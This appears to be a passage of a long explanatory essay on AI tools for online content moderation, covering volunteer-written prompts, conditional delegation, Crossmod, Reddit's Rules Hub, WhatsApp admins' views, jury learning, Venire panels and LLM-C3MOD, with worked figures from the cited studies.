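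The Bangladeshi moderators discussed the IELTS post because a person had noticed that it did not fit the rule neatly. A model told to "remove promotion" might have deleted it in a second, and the team would have had no reason to discuss it. Neumann and colleagues expect moderators who stop applying the rules to lose some of their knowledge of the community. They would then be less able to notice when a rule was outdated or to correct the model when it was wrong.

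Volunteer moderators also have limited control over the model. Commercial language models rank instructions from the company that developed the model first, then those from the business that built the service, and then those from its users. A volunteer's rule ranks low in this order, so even if the community treats it as binding, the model is supposed to follow it only when it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked instruction.

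The ranking will rarely matter for a ban on advertising, because a developer is unlikely to have given a conflicting instruction. It could matter for a support group where people describe self-harm, or for a queer community that uses reclaimed slurs, if the developer has told the model to treat such language as dangerous. A community that ran an open-weight model on its own computers could remove some of these layers, but not the tendencies the model learned in training.

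The support for these claims varies. Neumann and colleagues present an argument and collected no new data. It is documented that developers design models to rank instructions, and the paper cites research showing that models do not follow written instructions reliably and that users can sometimes trick them with text hidden in a post. The other claims are mostly predictions. Neumann and colleagues have not measured whether volunteers who adopt a prompt discuss fewer cases, lose expertise or rewrite their rules to suit a model.

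The predictions are plausible, and AutoModerator gives them some indirect support by showing that a tool can move practical control of the rules to whoever knows how to operate it. But AutoModerator also freed volunteers from repetitive work, and a team with more time might discuss difficult cases more often. Researchers could test the predictions by following communities before and after they adopt a prompt, counting how many moderators help change the rules and checking whether those moderators still agree on difficult posts when they judge them without the model.

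### Who can edit the prompt

The best reply to Neumann and colleagues is that prompts could give power to people who never had it. Hardly any volunteers can train a classifier, and many cannot write a regular expression, but anyone on the book club's team could type "comments about the novel *The Idiot* are fine". Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that prompts are appealing because changing a sentence is far easier than retraining a model.

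Writing a prompt might even encourage discussion. To instruct a model about the IELTS post, the Bangladeshi moderators would have to say whether they accepted it because the notes were free, because a regular member had posted them, or because they were useful. Each reason would lead to a different decision on the next post, and a new moderator could read the reason in the prompt instead of searching an old chat.

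But volunteers who can edit a sentence may not be able to control its effect. In Chance and Chang's tests of older models, added definitions changed the explanations more than the decisions, so volunteers need a way to check what their edits do. One easy way would be to keep a few dozen past disputes with the team's decisions and run the model on them after every edit. If the new sentence about free study materials also let through three old scams, the team would know before any student saw one. Better tools for writing and testing rules could make this routine.

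Volunteers would also need permission to read and change the prompt. If Facebook wrote one private prompt for every group, the Bangladeshi moderators would have less control than their banned-word list gives them now, and members would still blame them when the model removed a useful post.

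## Letting moderators decide where the AI may act

Neumann and colleagues argue that written instructions alone cannot fully control a model's behaviour. Volunteers therefore also have reason to limit which posts it may act on. One way to do this is conditional delegation, in which people check how the model handles real posts before it starts work and identify the kinds it handles reliably. Other posts go to a reviewer or a different model, or stay up.

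Lai, Carton and colleagues proposed and tested the idea in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022). Their model was far weaker than current language models, so its error rates are out of date, but the study is still useful as an early test of whether ordinary people can tell where a model works well.

### Setting the limits in advance

In verification review, a person sees the model's suggestions one post at a time. This takes a lot of staff time, and automation bias can affect every decision. With conditional delegation, the person compares the model's right and wrong answers on a sample, then makes one decision about a whole class of posts. As with Meta's image banks, the software repeats any mistake in that decision on every similar post.

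Lai and colleagues used keywords as boundaries because many Reddit moderators already write keyword rules for AutoModerator. An ordinary keyword rule acts on every comment containing a certain word, while a delegation rule acts only on those the model also predicts are toxic. "You" would be a poor keyword rule because many harmless replies contain it. It worked well as a delegation rule on Wikipedia comments because the model was good at distinguishing personal attacks from ordinary mentions of another person.

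The study scored each participant's rules partly by their union precision. This is the share of toxic comments among all those that match at least one rule and that the model predicts are toxic:

union precision = |*T* ∩ *M* ∩ *C*| / |*M* ∩ *C*|

*C* is the set of comments containing at least one chosen word, *M* is the set the model predicts to be toxic, and *T* is the set that is actually toxic. The vertical bars mean the number of comments in a set, and ∩ means the comments that belong to both sets. The formula gives the precision of the model alone if *C* is removed, and the precision of ordinary keyword rules if *M* is removed. A comment that matches several rules counts only once, and common words affect the result more than rare ones.

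Suppose a cooking forum gets 1,000 toxic comments a month. A model flags 1,000 comments, of which 700 are toxic. Many of its mistakes are comments about beating eggs or roasting a chicken. The moderators find that the model is much more reliable on comments that address another member and don't mention food, so they let it act only on those.

| | Comments flagged | Toxic | Harmless | Precision | Share of all toxic comments |
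|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 70% | 70% |
| Inside the delegated region | 400 | 380 | 20 | 95% | 38% |
| Outside it | 600 | 320 | 280 | 53% | 32% |

Delegation reduces wrongful removals from 300 to 20, but it also reduces the number of toxic comments the software catches from 700 to 380. Whether this is a good trade depends on what happens to the other 600 flagged comments. In the study's design, as with AutoModerator, nobody acts on comments that the moderators' rules don't cover. If the cooking forum's moderators read those 600 comments at 30 seconds each, they would spend five hours a month and could find up to 320 more toxic comments.

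Raising the model's threshold also trades recall for precision, but it relies on the model's confidence. On the study's Reddit comments, even a threshold of 0.93 gave only 58% precision. Delegation lets people add knowledge that the score may not reflect, such as what "roast" usually means on a cooking forum.

### Ten rules from people who had never seen the model

Lai and colleagues recruited 240 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and excluded six who did badly on practice questions. Half worked with about 23,000 comments from Wikipedia, which was also the source of the model's training data. The other half worked with about 22,000 comments from Reddit, on which the model was much less accurate.

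Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four interfaces. All four let participants search for a word and read the comments that contained it.

- The manual interface showed nothing else, and participants used it to write ordinary keyword rules.
- The second interface added the model's prediction for each comment.
- The third also highlighted the words behind each toxic prediction.
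- The fourth also listed the 15 words that the model relied on most often.

Participants had to submit at least ten rules, and most stopped soon after that. They earned a bonus for catching many toxic comments and lost some of it for catching harmless ones. Participants saw no figures for the model's accuracy, because moderators who adopt an existing model often have no such figures for their own community.

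The delegation rules were more precise than the model alone on both datasets. They also beat the manual keyword rules on Wikipedia comments, but not on Reddit comments, partly because a few slurs and insults were so reliably toxic there that a simple keyword rule worked very well. People can therefore improve a model by restricting where it acts, but a poor model may still be no better than a word list.

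Explanations did not make the rules more precise. The list of 15 words helped people write rules faster, but on Reddit it made the rules as a set less precise than the manual ones. More than half of the people using delegation on Reddit chose a common swear word that was on the list. On Wikipedia, that word was a good sign of an attack, but it was a worse one on Reddit, where people also swear in harmless comments. Only six of the 15 listed words gave better precision on Reddit than the model alone. Participants seem to have treated the list as a set of recommendations, although it showed only which words the model used, not where the model was right.

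They also trusted the model about equally on both datasets, although it was much worse on one. People who can identify where a model does better may still fail to notice that it is poor overall. A moderation team would need to test the model on posts the team has already judged, and Lai and colleagues point out that real moderators usually have records of past decisions.

The comparison with the model alone also gave delegation some advantage, because delegation acted on fewer comments, which often makes it easier to be precise. A stricter test would raise the model's threshold until it acted on the same number of comments and then compare the two. The participants were not moderators, and the study did not test whether experienced moderators would have chosen better words.

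Lai and colleagues also tried a version of the model without delegation in a real Reddit community. It only reported comments to the moderators, who soon tired of the false alarms and asked the researchers to switch it off. The researchers give no figures for this trial, so it is weak evidence about the model's accuracy, but it shows that software can burden moderators even when it never removes anything.

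### Who is speaking

Lai and colleagues designed conditional delegation for large numbers of "relatively low-stakes decisions". They reasoned that hiding one comment, or sending it for further review, has limited consequences. That is a fair assumption for an insult on a cooking forum, but less so for the Argentine poem, whose removal also put a strike on the user's account, or for someone who loses an account they need for work.

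Keywords also reveal little about who is speaking. The model wrongly flagged a Reddit comment by a Pakistani person who had been banned from a game's chat for using a short word for Pakistanis that is widely considered a slur. The writer had used the word for 14 years. A rule delegating comments with that word to the model would have let it act on this complaint. Excluding the word from delegation would have protected the writer, but human moderators would then have had to find real racial abuse containing it themselves.

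High overall precision can hide this problem. The 20 harmless comments that the cooking forum still removes could all come from the same few members. If so, a rule that is 95% precise for the forum could be wrong nearly every time it removes one of their comments.

*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) explains that Reddit communities with the same written rule, such as one asking members to be civil, can also differ in what they count as a violation, and that their stated rules rarely capture these criteria in full. A team that copies another community's keyword list may therefore adopt restrictions that would baffle its own members.

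### Using agreement between communities

*Crossmod* (2019), by Chandrasekharan, Gandhi and colleagues, describes a Reddit moderation tool they designed after interviewing 11 moderators from 10 communities. Crossmod combines many classifiers that have learned from different communities' past removals, and moderators can configure it to suit their own workflow. Where it may act depends on the classifiers' predictions instead of the words in the comment.

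*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) measures agreement among 100 classifiers, each trained for a different community. Every classifier predicted whether its own community would have removed each of about two million comments that had been removed from Reddit. A comment that 95 classifiers would remove probably breaks a norm that most of Reddit shares, while one that only five would remove may break a local rule. A cautious moderation team could let software act on the first kind and review the second kind itself.

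In a simulation using conversations from two very large communities, four moderators reviewed comments that Crossmod had scored. Crossmod's overall accuracy was 86%, and the moderators said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged. But 98.3% of those comments were still online. The communities' moderators may have missed them or chosen to tolerate them. If they chose to tolerate them, Crossmod would have enforced a stricter standard than the communities wanted. The four moderators may also have judged isolated comments more strictly than they would in a busy forum.

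Agreement between communities is least helpful where a community differs from the rest. In a talk at the University of Illinois, Crossmod's developer reported that most Reddit communities reject racist and homophobic speech but not speech that mocks religion or nationality. A religious community might therefore want to remove mockery that most classifiers would allow. In a queer community that reclaims slurs, classifiers from other communities may all flag members' ordinary speech for removal. The community could set the software to ignore those flags, but it would lose much of the benefit of combining classifiers.

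The talk also mentioned that a community with more than 14 million members was using Crossmod. According to *Learning for Detecting Norm Violation in Online Communities* (2021), one weakness of Crossmod was that it did not show moderators which part of a comment had triggered the flag. They could see that a setting was wrong without knowing how to fix it. *MoMoE* (2025) uses a similar combination of models and adds explanations, although explanations did not help Lai and colleagues' participants choose better rules.

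### Better boundaries than keywords

For socially sensitive enforcement, a boundary should reflect what makes a decision difficult. The table gives some illustrative settings, which have not been tested.

| Boundary | Software might act alone on | People would decide on |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Fake tickets in a concert group | Discussions of what a slur means |
| Language | Languages in which a recent audit found few mistakes | Other languages, and posts that mix two |
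| Target | Repeated insults aimed at another member | Words people use about themselves |
| Severity of sanction | Hiding a comment until someone reviews it | Suspending an account |
| Current crisis | Routine posts in an ordinary week | Posts about a protest or conflict that is under way |

Some of these boundaries are much easier to apply than others. The software can always distinguish hiding a comment from suspending an account, and people can switch off delegation on the first day of a crisis. But identifying the target of an insult requires interpreting the post. A model that mislabels a friendly greeting as an attack may also label it as aimed at another member, which would allow the AI to act on a post that the boundary was supposed to protect. It is safer to combine a judgement about the text with something the model does not have to interpret, such as the severity of the penalty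 or where the post appeared.

Moderators could set the AI's powers by language, which is fairly easy to identify when a post uses only one. In the Twitter audit, the best classifier did far worse in Turkish than in French. A platform with those results would have reason to let the AI do less in Turkish.

The team also has to read enough comments before trusting a boundary. Suppose a moderator checks a random sample of 20 comments that the model would remove and finds that all 20 are toxic. A region with a true precision of only 86% would still produce that result about one time in 20. For a perfect sample of 100, the equivalent precision is 97%. If only a few comments in the region come from people who reclaim a slur, a random sample could miss them, so the team would need to look for them deliberately.

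A boundary also needs to be tested again when the model changes, and a company may replace a model without changing anything users can see. Lai and colleagues did not study how people would update their rules.

In 2026, Reddit began offering moderators some of this control through Rules Hub, which uses language models to enforce communities' written rules. It has been testing the tool in about 700 communities. Reddit told moderators, as quoted by Social Media Today, that they choose which rules the software enforces and whether it sends a suspected violation to their queue, filters it or removes it. They can preview the results before switching a rule on and read logs afterwards. According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), the tool is optional and checks whether a post violates the "intent" of a rule. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new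 Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Rules Hub and two related tools will eventually replace AutoModerator's enforcement functions.

Moderators can choose which sanctions the AI may apply under each rule, an approach close to conditional delegation. A team could let the software remove advertising but have it send suspected hate speech to moderators for review. A single rule can still be too broad for one setting. "Be civil" covers both a stream of abuse and two friends teasing each other, and the team may trust the model with only one of these cases.

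### What WhatsApp admins would hand over

The limits moderators set on AI can also depend on how well group members know each other. WhatsApp cannot read messages in private groups because they are end-to-end encrypted, so each group's admins do the moderating. In *Creating Group Rules with AI*, Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked 20 admins in India how they would divide this work with software. Their groups ranged from fewer than 20 relatives or friends to more than 100 students or neighbours.

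Each session lasted about an hour and had two parts. First, the admin used Meta AI, the chatbot built into WhatsApp, to write rules for their own group. Then they looked at mock-up screens in which the chatbot read the group's messages, reported problems, warned members who broke the rules and suggested new rules. The chatbot never had access to real messages, so the second part shows what admins expected to want, not how they would use a working system.

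Most admins gave the chatbot very little information and got back 12 to 15 generic rules. Some were still useful. The admin of a support group for people with albinism, which can affect eyesight, liked a rule asking members to keep audio messages short and clear. The group relied heavily on audio but had never written such a rule. However, the chatbot left out purchasing instructions that a group buying beauty products together needed, and it proposed banning all business promotion in a neighbourhood group whose admin wanted to allow it for local businesses.

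In small groups, written rules could themselves be a problem. The chatbot told one family to support each other "through thick and thin", and the admin deleted the line because relatives didn't need a rule for that. Another admin expected friends to laugh at him for posting any rules.

Admins were generally willing to let software summarise violations and spot trends, especially in large groups where they could not read everything. They were more reluctant to hand over decisions that could damage a relationship. Many wanted to contact a friend personally, perhaps with a message AI had helped draft, because an automatic warning would seem cold. They also doubted that the software would understand sarcasm, film references or messages that mixed languages.

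But some admins wanted software to handle the confrontation. A woman who ran a large group of mostly male computer science students said she would let AI warn strangers who posted sexual jokes, because they might harass her if she did it herself. A few admins of close-knit groups also liked the idea of AI correcting an older relative, because a correction from them could seem disrespectful. The same message might therefore call for an automatic warning in one group and a private conversation in another. Admins know which response suits their group, but a model couldn't infer it from the message alone.

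The admins also wanted to limit the AI's access to messages. Almost all opposed sharing political views, health information or home addresses with it, but they broadly accepted sharing links to news articles and videos. Some wanted to be able to withdraw access during elections or emotional discussions. Several felt they had no right to grant access without the members' consent. Conditional delegation, as Lai and colleagues tested it, does not address consent, because one person chooses the rules and the people whose comments are affected have no say.

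Admins who liked the suggested rules still wanted to discuss them with other admins or with the group before adopting them. One admin, from a group of former colleagues, was pleased that "the AI does the thinking for me", which is close to what Neumann and colleagues fear. The study cannot show whether regular use would make that attitude more common. It included only one admin from each group and no ordinary members, and all the admins had attended or were attending college. Nayak and colleagues recommend letting admins edit rules together, ask members for feedback and give the model examples of acceptable local slang.

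## Sending disputed posts to panels and giving reviewers context

Conditional delegation leaves the harder posts to people, but even people who know a community's rules well sometimes decide the same post differently. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which Reddit moderators reviewed the same comments and disagreed on 13% of them in one study and 23% in the other. The moderators' judgements differed from the communities' actual decisions more often, in 26% to 28% of cases.

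In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) looked for disputes in 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 mostly political Reddit communities. About one action in seven belonged to a case where at least two moderators had made opposite decisions. In 87% of these cases, a bot acted first and a person acted last, usually to restore what the bot had removed, so most of the disputes were people correcting a crude filter. The data end in November 2022, before communities could use current language models.

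When two people disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experienced moderators correcting newer ones. It could also mean that senior moderators get the last word whether or not they are right.

### What a single label hides

Developers usually train a classifier on one label per post, chosen by majority vote among annotators. A post that all five annotators called hateful therefore gets the same label as one that three called hateful and two did not. Such splits were common in the Twitter audit.

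Some of these splits come from carelessness, but many don't. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, where annotators had highlighted the words behind their choice. In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, the two annotators had highlighted substantially overlapping words, so they had noticed the same evidence but judged it differently. The study tried three ways of training models, including on the full spread of labels, and none improved accuracy on the boundary posts.

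### Choosing whose judgement a model copies

If no label is simply correct, someone has to decide whose judgement the software should follow. A majority vote makes that decision by default, in favour of whichever group supplied the most annotators. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed making it openly. Their method works like this:

1. Annotators rate posts and answer questions about themselves, such as their gender, race and politics.
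2. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new post.
3. Whoever runs the system fills twelve jury seats by specifying what kind of person should have each one.
4. For each new post, the software draws 100 juries that fit the specification, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury.
5. The median of those averages is the verdict. The software also shows how many juries would have decided differently, and the smallest change in seats that would reverse the verdict.

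Suppose ratings run from 0 to 4, and an average of 1 or more counts as toxic. For one comment, the model predicts an average rating of 1.8 from women and 0.7 from men. A jury of three women and nine men averages 0.975, so the comment stays up. Replacing one of the men with a woman raises the average to about 1.07, and the comment comes down. The jury's makeup can also vary by post, for example with more women judging comments about women.

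The researchers used 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each. A standard model's prediction of an individual's rating was off by 0.90 points on average, compared with 0.61 for jury learning. The standard model was particularly inaccurate for Black annotators, and jury learning made a larger improvement for them, reducing the average error from 1.12 to 0.65 points.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 Discord and Reddit moderators to compose juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-White people and changed about 14% of the verdicts. The verdicts that changed tended to be on comments the annotators had disagreed about. This shows that the choice of jury affects verdicts, but not that the new verdicts were better, because there was no agreed answer to compare them with.

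None of the jurors sees the post, and they cannot ask what a word means in context or persuade each other. A platform that acted directly on the verdicts would still be using full automation, although it could tell users that a diverse jury had approved the removal. Gordon and colleagues warn that companies might use juries to avoid blame, and they argue that the company remains responsible. In their example scenario, a site owner ends up using the predictions only to decide which comments human moderators see first.

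### Venire and the second opinion

Venire uses similar predictions to decide when several real moderators should vote. Koshy and colleagues built it as a layer over Reddit's moderation queue:

1. A model learns from the community's moderation log how each moderator tends to decide.
2. When someone reports a comment, the model predicts what each member of the team would do with it.
3. The moderator who opens the case can look at these predictions, then chooses whether to remove the comment and whether to start a panel.
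4. If the moderator doesn't start one, Venire may recommend it. It does this when it predicts that neither side would reach 70% of the team, or that at least 80% of the team would disagree with this moderator.
5. A panel case stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and the majority decides. Moderators can't see which way the others voted until they have voted themselves.

The researchers tested the idea by simulation. For each comment, they picked one rater's decision at random. If the comment went to a panel, they added a second rater, and a third if the first two disagreed. They checked how often the result matched the majority of all the raters. On the dataset Gordon and colleagues used, sending just over 30% of comments to panels was nearly as good as sending all of them.

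In a more realistic test, about 60% of comments had to go to panels, many more than in the earlier test. Crowdworkers applied a rule against rudeness from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community for debating opinions, and the model had only 3,280 comments to learn from. The model was right 62% of the time about whether people would largely agree on a comment. The crowdworkers did no better when they tried to predict this themselves.

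For every 1,000 comments, sending 30% to panels would add 300 to 600 reviews, depending on how often a third vote was needed. Sending 60% would add 600 to 1,200, a noticeable difference for volunteers who are already behind.

The best strategy in both tests was to send a comment to a panel when the first decision looked unusual for the team. Choosing the comments most likely to divide people uncovered more disagreements than choosing at random, but on the larger dataset it hardly improved consistency. The table, which assumes moderators vote independently, shows why.

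| Share of the team that would remove the post | Chance that one moderator removes it | Chance that a panel of three removes it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 65% | 65% | 72% |
| 55% | 55% | 57% |

A panel is good at catching a decision that most of the team would reject. When the team is almost evenly split, three votes are nearly as arbitrary as one because the result depends on who happens to be online. Such a case is more useful as a reason to discuss the rule. Koshy and colleagues interviewed eight moderators before building Venire, and three of them expected it to lead to policy changes for this reason.

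### What moderators thought of it

Most of the eight moderators liked the idea of a formal vote, since many already asked colleagues for second opinions in private chats. Several thought it would help new moderators, who could act on a difficult post knowing that others would catch a mistake. Five worried about the workload. One said that a post no longer matters after three days of waiting for an answer. Another, who had a job and a child, said it was sufficient to agree "enough" with the other moderators.

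Six moderators then tried Venire for about 20 minutes each, pretending to be new to r/ChangeMyView. They started panels when they could see both sides, and five considered starting one when the model's predictions differed from their own decision. Four also used the predictions as a reason not to start a panel.

Half of the six moderators said the model had not changed their view of whether a comment should stay up. But one said they would probably follow the model when they felt unsure and its prediction seemed certain. This is automation bias, and it would weaken a system designed to bring in more human judgement. Hiding the predictions until the moderator has made a first choice would reduce the risk, and two of the six already decided before looking at them.

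### When the model is confident and people are split

A system that sends posts to a person only when the model is unsure will miss posts on which the model is confident but people disagree. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial model on comments from a dataset that recorded the share of raters who called each one toxic. One comment sarcastically called women a "sub-species" and pretended to regret something they were allowed to do. The model gave it a 96% probability of being toxic, but only 40% of the raters had called it toxic, perhaps because the others read it as mocking sexism.

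A platform that automatically removes posts scored above 90% and sends less certain ones to a reviewer would delete this comment without anyone looking at it. If a moderation team were split like the raters and Venire predicted the split correctly, Venire would recommend a panel, because neither side would reach 70%.

The result for that comment was part of a wider pattern. Yadav tested whether the model's uncertainty could identify the quarter of comments that divided raters most. When one of these was paired with one other comment, the model was less sure about the divisive one only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. When the model was instead asked six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, counting the borderline answers identified the divisive comment 75% of the time.

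The remedy helped less on a smaller set of 435 comments, where it raised the figure only from 56% to 61%. It worsened results for Perspective API and other specialist classifiers, whose own uncertainty already matched human disagreement fairly well. The commercial model's confidence was also the better guide to which automatic decisions were likely to be serious mistakes. A platform might therefore need one signal to catch the model's errors and another to find posts that divide people.

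Comparing several models' labels is another way to find disputed posts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed with each other much more on texts that had divided human annotators. So when models disagree, people may well disagree too, but agreement between models does not guarantee that people agree.

### Background for reviewers from another country

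Some disagreements arise because a reviewer doesn't know what a phrase means. Platforms often lack reviewers who grew up with a language, so *LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could help people from other countries judge Korean comments. In a preliminary study, two graduate students from Indonesia and Germany read 16 comments in English translation and got 56% right. Both thought a call to "root out" pro-Japanese collaborators was offensive. They did not know that these collaborators were Koreans who had helped Japan's colonial government, and that Koreans widely condemn them.

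LLM-C3MOD first has GPT-4o find phrases in a comment that depend on Korean knowledge, search the web and write a short factual background without a verdict. Three copies of GPT-4o then judge the comment with that background. If all three agree, their decision is final. If they don't, three people read the same background and decide by majority.

Three non-Korean reviewers were 22% accurate on 12 comments without the background and 61% accurate with it. They judged the same comments twice, so extra time to think may explain some of the improvement. The main test used 171 comments that the researchers chose for requiring cultural knowledge, with two reviewers from Indonesia and one from Germany.

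| Comments | Number | GPT-4o alone | LLM-C3MOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three copies agreed | 143 | 72% | 78% |
| Copies disagreed, so people decided | 28 | 67% | 75% |
| All | 171 | 71% | 78% |

The paper's text gives GPT-4o's accuracy on the 28 disputed comments as 43%, but its breakdown by type of comment supports 67%. If the higher figure is correct, the reviewers got about two more comments right than GPT-4o did alone. Most of the overall improvement, about nine comments, came from the 143 that no person saw. The background and the agreement between copies may therefore have helped more than the human votes, although the test is too small to separate their effects.

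Park and colleagues report that the system reduced human work by 83.6%, because people saw only 28 of the 171 comments. That reduction is relative to having three people judge every comment. Three people judging 28 comments make 84 judgements, so the reduction relative to one reviewer per comment is about 51%, before counting the time reviewers spend reading the background.

The system also wrongly decided 31 of the 143 comments that it never sent to a person. Korean annotators had been split on 38 of the 143, and the system contradicted their majority on 17 of those. It contradicted the annotators on only 14 of the 105 comments on which they had agreed. Three copies of one model can make the same mistakes, but combining GPT-4o with models from two other companies did not help. The mixed group agreed less often, and its unanimous decisions were slightly less accurate.

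All these models were old by late 2026. Newer ones probably know more about Korea, but their background notes could still mislead a reviewer who cannot check them independently. A platform could reduce that risk by showing the notes' sources and letting the reviewer pass a comment to a Korean speaker.

### Arguing with the person who writes the note

Software can also challenge someone's reasoning while leaving the decision to them. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) tested this in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, using a task modelled on Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Users propose notes and other users rate them. Goldberg and colleagues explain that the system estimates how much of each rating reflects the rater's general outlook, and displays notes that people with different outlooks find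 helpful. Only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note get one displayed, which takes an average of 26 hours.

In the experiment, 893 Americans each wrote a note about a political post. GPT-4 then responded with counterarguments, supporting arguments or a neutral restatement, and the participants revised their notes. Another 1,354 people, both Democrats and Republicans, rated how helpful the notes were before and after revision. Telling writers that the feedback came from a human expert made no significant difference to how they used it.

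Notes that ended up closer to the feedback were more likely to improve. This link was stronger for counterarguments than for supportive feedback among Republican raters, but almost the same for both among Democratic raters. But writers incorporated counterarguments less than the other kinds of feedback.

These results are harder to interpret because Mohammadi and Yasseri measured engagement by how similar the revised note was to the feedback. Someone who pasted in GPT-4's text would therefore appear highly engaged. Someone who ignored a neutral restatement would also score fairly high, because the feedback repeated their own note. The experiment assigned the feedback at random, but writers chose how much of it to use, and better writers may have used it differently. A helpful note may also be inaccurate. The result fits the benefit of balanced arguments in the German reporting experiment,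 but it is weaker evidence.

*MoMoE* tells moderators where a suggestion came from. Like Crossmod, it combines models of different communities, but it can also use models of different types of violation. It picks the most relevant models for each comment, and GPT-4o then describes which models and norms led to the result. A moderator who learns that a suggestion came mainly from a model of r/AskHistorians, which has very strict rules, might reasonably ignore it on a forum for jokes. The researchers checked by hand that the explanations matched how the votes were combined, but the explanations do not show why an individual model voted as it did.

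### The costs of adding people

A panel of three can expose three moderators to a disturbing post instead of one. That may be worthwhile when moderators disagree about a reclaimed slur, but three people rarely need to watch the same violent video. Panels also take longer, so a threat could stay up while moderators wait for the last vote. One moderator suggested using Venire for appeals instead, so that the first decision could take effect immediately.

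A larger panel is not necessarily more representative. Suppose a fifth of a large moderation team belongs to the group that a slur targets. About half of randomly chosen three-person panels would include nobody from that group, and only about one in ten would have a majority from it. Panels could then decide more consistently than single moderators while overruling the people who understand the word best. Venire makes overruling them more likely if its model has learned the team's usual view, because it recommends a panel whenever a moderator departs from that view.

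Reserving panel seats for members of the targeted group, as jury learning allows, would give them more influence. But the platform would need to know who belongs to the group, and people may have good reasons not to disclose their sexuality or religion. Members of a group also disagree with each other, which is why Gordon and colleagues model individuals.

A rule like the one behind Community Notes would require agreement between people who usually disagree, instead of a simple majority. If panels used it to decide removals, it would stop one political side from silencing the other. But an attack on a minority would stay up whenever people outside that minority saw nothing wrong with it.

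Large platforms have provided little evidence about any of this. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI researchers develop new algorithm for more inclusive content moderation* (2022) reported that the jury learning team hoped to deploy its system on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. The tests of jury learning, Venire, LLM-C3MOD and MoMoE described above all used stored posts, and Koshy and colleagues list several questions to answer before moderators use Venire on a live community. By 2026, top contributors to X's Community Notes could use AI note writers to propose notes. But a note only adds information below a post, so even good results there would be weak evidence of how panels would handle removals or suspensions.
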